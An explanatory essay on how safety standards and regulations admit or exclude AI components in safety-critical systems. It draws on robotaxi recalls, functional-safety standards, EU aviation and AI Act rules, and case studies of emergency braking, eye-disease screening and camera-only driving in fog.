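On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo misjudged where a pickup would go as a tow truck pulled it backwards at an angle, and the Waymo hit the pickup. A few minutes later, a second Waymo running the same software made the same mistake and hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo later recalled all 444 cars with that software.

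Further recalls followed in 2024, after a Waymo hit a utility pole, and in 2025, after several had hit gates and chains. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, which can correct every car within days, faster than anyone could retrain human drivers. An update can also introduce a new fault into every car just as quickly.

Mileage is a poor guide to the risk of such a shared fault. If an error affects the whole fleet at once, 100 cars driving for a day provide closer to one independent test of it than 100. For faults triggered by rare events, such as an earthquake or a citywide power cut, the number of independent tests depends on how many of those events the fleet has driven through.

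Waymo's fleet has recently driven roughly 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance at the national rate. A software fault that had a 2.4 percent chance of happening each year and killed 100 people would add as many deaths on average. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance that high would take 125 years without such a disaster. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public only since 2020, so its excellent injury record does not rule out a risk of rare mass failure large enough to cancel out its benefits.

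There is no evidence that the risk is that high, and most software faults would injure one person at a time, which would give the company a chance to stop the fleet. Releasing an update to a few cars first also limits the damage from a fault that appears quickly. It helps much less with a fault that stays hidden until an unusual event affects an entire city, because by then every car may have the update.

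## How standards and laws already admit or exclude technologies

Regulators can't wait 125 years for a clean record, so several industries have written rules that use other criteria. Some rules discourage a technique where its failure would do serious harm. Others admit it if the maker can argue that it is safe. Still others allow it in one role at a time or forbid one particular use. The rules also differ over who has to prove what, which often determines whether a technology is admitted when evidence is thin.

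### Exclusion by technique

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Developers can't measure failure rates this low for software, so the standard grades development techniques for each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

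The current edition, from 2010, rates AI "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) says this is because AI may make software harder to specify correctly, understand, predict and test. At SIL 1 the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

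Sovrano and Masetti say that this rating practically forbids AI in many critical systems. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, also writes that the 2010 edition of the standard doesn't permit AI. But the same text defines "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, and says developers who use the technique anyway should justify it. On that definition, developers can still use AI if they convince an assessor that the advice doesn't apply.

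The entry in the standard also covers less than its reputation suggests. It is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and a network that detects pedestrians isn't correcting faults. The edition came out two years before AlexNet, the network whose success the National Academies call a turning point for deep learning in computer vision.

Deleting the entry would still not admit perception networks, because the standard also requires a specification to test the software against, and such a specification is hard to write for perception. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives pedestrian detection as an example. A developer may want a model to detect every pedestrian on the road, but it is hard to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair.

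IEC 61508 is more flexible about unpredictable hardware. Lundteigen explains that a device counts as type A if engineers know how it can fail and what it does when it fails, and have enough failure data. Any other device is type B, which usually includes controllers that run software. If 75 percent of a device's failures are harmless or detected in time, a single type A device can serve a SIL 2 function, but a single type B device can serve only a SIL 1 function. Adding a second device raises either limit by one level.

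Unpredictability therefore lowers the hardware's level by one, and adding a backup can restore it, much as supporters of safeguards would want. Backups help software less, because two copies of the same network fail on the same image.

Sovrano and Masetti report that standards for railways, machinery and the process industry are as strict about AI as IEC 61508. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to the railway rules would acknowledge machine learning's potential, but only in areas that are not safety-critical.

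### Sorting AI by class and role

TR 5469 offers a finer scheme than a single rating. It sorts AI by how well engineers can assure it:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a network's calculations may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

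The report also sorts AI by its role, which it calls the usage level. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network decides when to apply the emergency brake |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network checks whether the lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can decide automatically | AI writes the braking rule that the car will follow |
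| B2 | Helps develop a function that can't decide automatically | AI helps engineers write a warning display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the car early, so the emergency brake operates less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A network edits a video of the drive |

Class I is acceptable at every level under existing standards. Class II needs extra requirements at levels A to C. There is no accepted way to qualify Class III for those levels, so it can be used only at level D, where separation keeps it from affecting the safety function. A model may continue learning after installation only at level D.

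The decision about a camera network that brakes a car therefore depends on whether the network is Class II or III. TR 5469 doesn't settle this. It notes that the additional methods work better in some applications than in others, so the same network might be Class II in a car park and Class III on a motorway.

Adding a verified lidar brake, as in Perception Simplex, would probably move the learned system from level A1 to level C, because the lidar detector would then perform the guaranteed safety function. But the learned system would still have to be at least Class II, because it would affect how often the brake had to operate.

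Assigning a level also takes judgement. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown, so the researchers put the AI at level D. But operators who trust a reassuring prediction might delay acting, and the shutdown system would then have to step in more often. That is the kind of indirect effect that defines level C. Under TR 5469, an aid to a human supervisor can be at either level. The developer chooses the level, and a Class III model would be acceptable at D but not at C.

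TR 5469 contains only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. According to a draft of its first part published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to Class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to Class II software, but has no comparable route for Class III software. DPS's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, an Albanian catalogue entry, lists the software part as a final draft from June 2026. The new edition should appear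 in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

Sovrano and Masetti had expected the main safety standard to be revised or replaced by 2024, because it advised against uses of AI that the proposed EU AI Act would permit. The Act classifies AI safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply as high-risk, which means that companies may use them if they meet certain requirements.

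### Admission by argument

AI developers will need "alternative safety arguments" because their methods differ so much from those in conventional standards, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. It adds that British regulators accept an argument from first principles where no established standard fits. The car industry's newer standards work in a similar way.

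The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and it doesn't mention AI. Sovrano and Masetti take this omission to mean that AI is allowed. The Analog Devices engineer thought the advice in IEC 61508 would apply instead, at least in theory.

ISO 26262 still matters for the ordinary code around a neural network. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) checked 178 public collections of research code for driving perception. Only 7.3 percent had neither critical errors nor serious security weaknesses. In 39 percent, some code silently ignored errors, which could keep the rest of the car from detecting a failed lidar reading. Companies may rewrite such code before using it, but it is often their starting point.

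When low sun hides a stopped car, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. For a learned detector, the developer has to:

1. identify the conditions that could trigger a dangerous mistake, such as low sun behind a stopped car;
2. improve the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high;
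3. test the system in the known dangerous conditions;
4. search for unknown ones, for example by driving and simulation.

An overturned motorcycle is an unknown hazard until engineers discover that the detector misses it. It then becomes a known hazard, and a successful repair makes it a known situation that the car can handle. The developer keeps finding and repairing hazards until the remaining risk from both known and unknown ones is acceptable, but the standard doesn't set the acceptable level. One maker might require the car to be at least as safe as an average driver and another to match a careful one, so they could follow the same standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same camera.

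ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts this approach to AI. Developers must turn the vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate for stopped vehicles at a given distance and in given light. They must also show that the data cover the intended conditions, analyse the model's errors, and monitor it after release. The document lets developers choose the model, sensors and acceptable miss rate.

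UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and common oversights that the case must address. For learned perception, the developer must argue that the training and test data represent the operational design domain, and that the car can cope with objects the network doesn't recognise. An independent assessor reviews the case, but the standard doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

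UL 4600 also requires measurements that can reveal a false assumption after launch. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that the camera misses no more than one in 10,000 stopped vehicles in low sun. If the fleet then records three misses in its first 5,000 encounters, the claim is probably wrong, because a camera with that miss rate would miss three or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. The company would know this even if another sensor had prevented all three crashes.

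All three documents put the burden of proof on the developer, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The developer also writes the argument and may want a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger properly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A safety case for a camera could fail in the same way if the people preparing it assumed the camera was safe because it had worked for millions of miles in good light.

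### Admission in stages

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) admits machine learning according to how much authority it takes from people. At Level 1 the software assists a person, for instance by highlighting a runway in a camera image or suggesting an airport for a diversion. At Level 2 it works with a person and can make and carry out some decisions under that person's oversight. At Level 3 the software has most or all of the authority, and a person can do little or nothing to override it.

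EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2024 and proposed its first rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers the same levels, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, remain excluded. The guidance also excludes models that keep learning in service, so an applicant has to freeze the model before approval.

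The applicant bears the burden of proof. For a runway detector, that means defining the conditions it will operate in (such as altitude, angle of approach and visibility), showing that the training data cover them, and estimating how well the model will perform on images it hasn't seen. The system also has to monitor whether it is still within those conditions.

Staging lets aviation use a model that could never meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours by itself. If the software highlights the wrong strip of tarmac, a pilot can ignore it. This works only if pilots keep checking, and drivers who supervised reliable cars often stopped. A good record at Level 2 would be weak evidence of safety at Level 3, just as Tesla's supervised miles are weak evidence of safety without supervision.

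Driverless taxis already carry passengers at a level of autonomy that EASA has not allowed for machine learning in aircraft. This may be partly because a car can usually stop when the situation is unclear, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

### Exclusion by use

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep.

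The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, raise doubts about the scientific basis of these systems because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They list "limited reliability" and "limited generalisability" among the main shortcomings, which is close to a complaint about brittleness. They also describe the systems as intrusive and note that employers and schools have power over workers and students.

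Unreliability alone can't explain the ban. A shop may use the same software on its customers, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, even though it is no more reliable there. The ban also applies however accurate the software is. If a system read emotions perfectly, an employer could learn even more about what workers wanted to keep private, so the objection about intrusion would be stronger.

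The exception for safety also suggests that unreliability was not the main reason for the ban. A ban aimed at brittle technology would start with the uses where a mistake could injure someone. The Act instead exempts uses meant to protect people, presumably because their benefits could justify the intrusion. Exempt systems must still meet the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy and robustness.

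Unreliability strengthens the case for the ban, because a worker whom software wrongly labels as hostile may find it hard to challenge the result. But the imbalance of power seems to better explain why the ban applies where it does.

The ban applies no matter how well a particular product works, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it works badly. The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year, but removing one would require new legislation.

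### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In Europe, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of vehicle. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations, which many countries outside Europe also apply. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h (37 mph) and later allowed up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

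For a car limited to 60 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves about 1.4 seconds to react. The maker must also explain how the car will detect conditions that shorten its range and how it will respond, such as by slowing down. The regulation doesn't specify which sensors to use, so a maker could use cameras alone if it could convince the authority that they were sufficient in glare.

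A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, including robotaxis, suggests but does not require a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The average American death rate is about 3.6 times higher. By the rule of three, showing through driving alone that a vehicle meets the limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Waymo has driven less than a third of that distance. Authorities therefore can't demand that much driving before approval, and have to judge the manufacturer's tests, simulations and safety management instead.

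A broader UN regulation on automated driving is meant to extend this approach to more countries. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules, for a planned vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

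In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests whether a driverless car can detect a stopped vehicle in low sun. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, but it has to prove its case if the maker challenges the order in court. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could do this by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. That ruling helps the government in cases involving neural networks, because nobody may be able to explain why one missed an obstacle. But the government still has to find the failures, and the maker holds most of the data.

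Some states add their own controls. In California, a company can certify its own vehicle but needs state approval before it carries passengers. The state suspended Cruise's permits.

Approval before sale can go wrong too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their European emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. Even without cheating, developers could tune a perception system to a fixed set of test obstacles, so that it passes the tests but fails on other obstacles. The authority also depends on the maker to disclose known weaknesses. If the authority asks for too much evidence, it may keep out cars that would have saved lives. Kalra and Groves tried to estimate how many lives such a delay could lose.

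If a carmaker can't show how its car handles glare, a European authority can withhold approval and keep the car off the road. In the United States, the car can stay on sale while NHTSA gathers evidence, as Tesla's cars have since the agency opened its investigation in October 2024.

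## How to decide whether a capability suits a function

Both approval before sale and recall afterwards require someone to judge whether a particular capability is good enough for a particular job. The seven questions below combine the arguments and standards described so far, each of which supplies part of a method. No single standard contains all seven.

1. What happens if the component misses something, and what happens if it raises a false alarm?
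2. Does it add protection to an existing arrangement, or replace some?
3. Can someone limit the conditions of use and enforce the limit?
4. Can the system detect that it is outside those conditions?
5. Is there a safe state, and enough time to reach it?
6. Can the maker show that failures are as rare as they need to be?
7. What would people realistically use instead?

The order of the questions matters because the early answers determine how strong the later ones must be. If neither kind of error can hurt anyone, the function isn't safety-critical and the remaining questions are unnecessary. If the component only adds protection, the main comparison is between the harm it prevents and the harm its false alarms cause. If it replaces protection, it needs good answers on limits, self-detection and a safe state, or something else must make up for what it lacks. The question about alternatives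 comes last because it can reverse the conclusion. A flawed component may be better than none, but even a fairly good one may be a poor choice if a safer one costs little more.

### Adding protection and replacing it

Suppose a driver fails to brake for one in 10,000 of the stopped vehicles ahead. Adding an emergency brake that detects only half of all stopped vehicles would reduce collisions to one in 20,000. If the same component replaced the driver, the car would hit half of the stopped vehicles, 5,000 times as many as with the driver alone.

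This assumes that the brake and the driver fail independently. Darkness impairs both, so the real benefit would be smaller. It also assumes that drivers stay as careful as before. If they relied on the brake and failed twice as often, the benefit would disappear. In this way, an addition can gradually turn into a replacement without any change to the equipment.

The safety standard IEC 61508 limits failures per hour for functions that work continuously and failures per use for those that act only occasionally. Lohn puts the most lenient limit for occasional functions at roughly one failure in ten uses. An automatic brake that misses half of all obstacles falls far short of that, but it would still prevent half of the collisions. An added safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even if its failure rate is too high for any standard to allow it as the only safeguard. However, its false alarms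 need an hourly limit because they could occur at any moment of driving.

Carmakers already consider part of the list when they grade hazards under ISO 26262. The grade depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved can control it. A life-threatening hazard that arises often and nobody can control gets the strictest grade, D. In the scheme Lohn sets out, the grade drops by one if the situation is one step rarer or one step easier to control. Removing the driver therefore raises the grade of a missed obstacle, and keeping the car off snowy roads lowers it.

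Lohn's examples of grade D include some kinds of unwanted braking. A missed obstacle would usually get a more lenient grade if a driver is there to brake, so designers of emergency brakes have a reason to accept more misses to reduce false alarms. But the three factors don't include the crashes a component prevents or how the component compares with the alternative.

### What readiness levels measure

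Cummings proposes the simpler test of whether the technology is mature. Several US government departments now measure maturity with versions of NASA's technology readiness levels, a scale that dates from the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 9 the finished system has succeeded in real missions.

Cummings emphasises the step from a relevant environment (level 6) to a realistic one (level 7). Under the defence department's definitions in the US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide*, a relevant environment can be a simulation of the real one. Level 7 requires a prototype close to the planned system, working in an operational environment such as an actual vehicle. She cites an audit of military technologies that officials had placed at level 7 when they were at level 6. In those programmes,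 60 percent of the cost growth came after production began.

Cummings placed driverless cars at level 6 in 2021, and whether that rating was reasonable depends on the environment she had in mind. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, so its cars were already working in the operational environment for that service, which put them at level 7 at least. Cummings wanted driverless cars to work in all weather, and by that standard her rating was reasonable.

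Waymo has since driven 271 million driverless miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which meets the definition of level 9 for the places and conditions those miles cover. They don't include appreciable snow, so they aren't enough to establish that the cars have reached level 7 for driving anywhere in any weather. Cummings concludes that a system should be able to work in its "intended operational domains". By that standard, her general statement about driverless cars was too pessimistic even when she made it. Waymo's level doesn't carry over to Tesla's Cybercab, because the two have different sensors and software. Entering commercial service doesn't put the Cybercab at level 9 either, since that level requires successful operation and the Cybercab's record is still short.

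A readiness level is also a poor measure of safety. GAO states that a readiness assessment doesn't assign a level of risk or assess whether a system can meet its performance goals. If a car completes 1,000 trips without a crash and its maker declares it proven, its true crash rate could still be as high as one in 333 trips, by the rule of three. The level doesn't account for the effects of a false alarm, whether a fallback exists, or whether an update has changed the software since the assessment.

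Cummings gives a system the readiness level of its least mature part. Her example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose basic design had flown for more than fifty years but whose new control software was, in her estimate, at level 5 or 6. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) uses the same rule. The rule is sensible for judging maturity, since new software can make an old aircraft untested. But it can mislead when judging safety, because two moderately reliable channels can form a very reliable system if they fail independently.

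She also points out that NASA's levels never mention software. That is true of the list she prints, but GAO reproduces separate software definitions from NASA and the defence department, both older than her article. These definitions suit neural networks badly. Developers are expected to have removed most bugs by NASA's level 7, but a network that misses an overturned motorcycle may contain no bug that anyone could remove. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists further scales for algorithms, machine learning, data and human factors. Each may help a developer plan the work, but a regulator would still have to ask what happens when the system fails.

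### Three uses of computer vision

The table gives short answers to the seven questions for three uses of computer vision.

| | Emergency braking with a driver | Automatic screening for diabetic eye disease | Camera-only driverless travel in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss | Leaves the driver to brake, as before | Delays treatment and can cost sight | Can kill |
| A false alarm | Can cause a crash from behind | Causes an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor | Can cause a crash from behind |
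| Adds or replaces | Adds | Depends on the patient | Replaces the driver |
| Enforceable limits | Software can restrict the speed range | Staff check age and history; software refuses poor images | Partial, since fog can form during a trip |
| Self-detection | Partial, but less depends on it | Good for poor images, bad for other diseases | Doubtful |
| Safe state | Leaving control to the driver | Referral, usually with weeks to arrange it | Depends on the road |
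| Showing the failure rate | Possible from crash records | Possible in a trial of 900 people | Impractical by driving alone |
| Alternative | No automatic braking | A specialist's examination, or none | Another sensor, or waiting |

### Emergency braking

The largest field study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The study used records of 7.7 million vehicles in crashes across 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

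The researchers compared these crashes with control crashes, which the system shouldn't affect. If cars with the system have 51 front-to-rear crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars without it have 100, the reduction is 49 percent. This comparison largely corrects for differences in how much people drive. Such studies often use crashes in which the car was struck from behind as the control. This can hide the harm from false braking, which would add to the control crashes and make the system look better.

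The records show whether a car left the factory with the braking system, but not whether the driver had switched it off. The system may therefore prevent more crashes when it is on than the study suggests.

Braking for pedestrians had a much smaller effect. PARTS found 8.5 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 IIHS study found 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The two studies covered different vehicles and crashes, so the benefit for pedestrians remains uncertain.

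False braking is the new hazard, and NHTSA has investigated it in several Honda models. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), on the CR-V and Accord, lists 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related to it. For 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA counted 475 incidents, including three crashes, with eight people injured. These are counts of reports, so they don't give the true rate.

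As a rough calculation, suppose one car in 200 would hit the vehicle ahead each year without the system. Among 295,125 cars, that is about 1,480 crashes a year, and a 49 percent reduction would prevent about 720 of them. If owners and Honda reported only one in 20 of the crashes that false braking caused, the true number would be 60 over several years, far fewer than the system would prevent in one.

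The answer could be different for a heavy lorry. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that, among vehicles with emergency braking, each 1,000-pound decrease in weight was associated with about 4 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. American lorries can weigh 80,000 pounds, and sudden braking can make the trailer swing round. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose lorry jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its brakes activated for no reason. The magazine represents truckers who oppose a mandate, and one incident can't show how often this happens. But a regulator would need separate evidence for lorries, because braking in response to a false alarm has different consequences for them.

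A more demanding function can also change the verdict. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, in National Law Review, reports that a 2024 federal standard would require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in darkness. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that in the agency's preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Emergency braking may therefore be at level 9 for its current job but at a lower level for the job in the standard.

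The carmakers' trade association says the standard would make braking unpredictable and erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association has sued to block it, but its concern has a physical basis. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, a car at speed v with deceleration a has to start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit. At 6 metres per second squared, that is 0.9 seconds at 25 mph but 2.3 seconds at 62 mph. At 62 mph, a driver who plans to change lanes may not have started steering by then, so the software has to brake before it can tell whether the driver will avoid the vehicle, and a better camera wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

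Waiting also puts lives at risk. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, and safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). How many more people would die because of the delay depends on whether carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline without much more false braking. The proposal would also add procedures to check that the system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. These checks would help keep drivers from relying on automatic braking that no longer works.

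### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment can often prevent loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina to determine, without a doctor interpreting the images, whether a patient needs to see a specialist.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested diagnostic software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease, then compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. The software detected the disease in 87.2 percent of people who had it (sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not (specificity). Both results exceeded their targets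 of 85 and 82.5 percent, although the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82 percent. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company funded the trial.

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss 13 of them and refer 84 healthy people. A miss is serious, but the disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may still detect it in time. An unnecessary referral costs money and causes worry but rarely injures anyone. By contrast, a car that missed 13 percent of stopped vehicles would be an unacceptable replacement for a driver.

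The trial could be this small because each patient is a separate test and about a quarter of the participants had the disease. A car, by contrast, may drive hundreds of thousands of miles without encountering a particular hazard.

The software also gives no result when a photograph is too poor to judge, a limit that is hard to enforce on the road. The clinic can then take another photograph or refer the patient. In the trial, the software could give a result for 96 percent of participants. Withholding a result is safe only if the patient then sees a specialist.

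Refusals can be much more frequent under real working conditions. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a different system, made by Google, that rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images in clinics in Thailand, partly because nurses often had to take them in rooms that weren't dark enough. The system refused images as designed, but many patients then faced a trip to a specialist that it was supposed to spare them.

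The check on image quality doesn't detect every case outside the system's abilities. A sharp photograph may show another eye disease that the software wasn't trained to detect, and the patient could then take a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy. The authorisation therefore excludes people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision, and staff have to enforce that limit by asking patients about their symptoms.

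Whether screening software adds protection or replaces it depends on what the patient would otherwise do. Suppose specialists find 95 percent of cases among the patients they examine, but only half of all patients see one. Specialists would then find about 48 of every 100 cases. Software that finds 87 percent of cases and reaches 90 percent of patients would find about 78. But for patients who would have seen a specialist anyway, the software is a slightly worse replacement.

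In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested how automatic screening affects attendance at eye examinations. Everyone offered automatic screening at the clinic completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor. The case for automatic screening is therefore good where many patients miss their examinations, but weak where nearly everyone already attends.

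### Driverless travel in fog with cameras alone

A driverless car that uses only cameras identifies its surroundings much less accurately in fog. Suppose fog reduces visibility to 50 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 48 mph. It can therefore avoid a stopped vehicle if it detects the reduced visibility and has already slowed to that speed or below.

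But stopping on a motorway may transfer the danger to the car behind. A human driver who approaches at 67 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react will cover 45 of the 50 metres before braking, and will hit the stopped car at about 65 mph. Pulling onto the shoulder would be safer, but it depends on cameras that the fog has impaired.

The car may also misjudge how far it can see. The detector finds no obstacles in an image of thick fog, just as it finds none in an image of an empty road. Software can estimate visibility from the most distant lane marking it can detect, but NHTSA alleges that Tesla's monitor for degraded visibility repeatedly reacted late or not at all. Lohn argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes less valuable as automation increases, because a human is less able to take over. The car still needs to detect these problems, but without a driver it also needs a safe way to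 respond.

Test driving alone can't realistically show that such a car is safe in fog. Showing that it matches the average American death rate would take about 250 million miles without a death, all of them in fog. If one mile in 100 is foggy, the fleet would have to drive 25 billion miles in total. If human drivers die three times as often in fog, showing that the car matches them there would take a third as many miles, which is still over 8 billion.

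A robotaxi company can fairly easily add another sensor or wait for the fog to lift. The answers therefore support excluding camera-only driverless travel in fog on fast roads, though changing one answer can change this conclusion.

Adding radar would help the car detect that its cameras have failed and then continue slowly to an exit. The radar would need to detect stationary vehicles and trigger the brakes by itself. People reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so roads with pedestrians would need separate tests.

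Closing the service in fog would need no new hardware. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, explains in Frueh's article that safety engineers often restrict a system's domain to get the performance they need, while machine learning researchers usually want a model that works everywhere. But the company would have to rely on forecasts, and fog can form in patches. If 1 percent of driving hours are foggy and the company avoids 95 percent of them, its cars will still meet fog in one hour in 2,000 and will need a safe way to end those trips.

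The answer about stopping is different on slow streets. At 25 mph, the car can stop within about 16 metres and a driver behind at the same speed within about 27, both well within the 50 metres of visibility. Camera-only service might be acceptable there if the company could show that its cars reliably recognise fog and slow down.

### What an exclusion should specify

When a technology isn't mature enough, GAO advises programme managers to consider a mature alternative, discuss changing the requirements, or continue developing the technology. In the fog case, these options are adding radar, keeping to slow streets, and improving the cameras and software. An exclusion should be specific enough to leave all of them open. It should state the function, the conditions, the reason, and the evidence that would lift it. With illustrative figures, a rule for fog might contain the following:

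- **Function:** detecting obstacles for a car without a driver, when cameras are the only means of doing so.
- **Conditions:** speeds above 30 mph when visibility is below 100 metres.
- **Reason:** the cameras can miss obstacles without the car recognising it, and stopping in the lane can cause another crash.
- **Evidence:** tests in fog showing that the car detects stopped vehicles and people in time, recognises when it can't, and then reaches a safe place.

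Controlled tests can provide this evidence much faster than public driving. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 obstacles. But the trials have to vary the fog, lighting, obstacles and background in proportions that resemble real roads. If a network always gives the same output for the same image, repeating one scene 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

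Permission should apply only to the version of the system that passed the tests. According to Frueh, Dietterich wants developers to detect new situations after launch, collect data on them, then retrain and revalidate the system. If an update changes how the car perceives obstacles, the maker should repeat the relevant tests, because the old results may no longer hold.

The reason for excluding a technology determines what evidence could justify lifting the exclusion. If the reason is unreliability, as it mainly is in Amodei's refusal over fully autonomous weapons, whoever imposes the exclusion should state how reliable a system must be. If the reason is intrusion or unequal power, as it mostly seems to be in the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, legislators should state that no performance test will lift the ban.

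An exclusion based on reliability also needs a review date. IEC 61508's advice against AI, for example, dates from 2010. A regulator may still have good reasons for an exclusion, but they should be based on current systems.

### Where the value judgements enter

A checklist can make moral choices look like technical ones. Even the first question requires someone to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. In eye screening, more sensitive software would find more disease but send more healthy people to specialists. No measurement can determine how many unnecessary visits are worth one earlier diagnosis.

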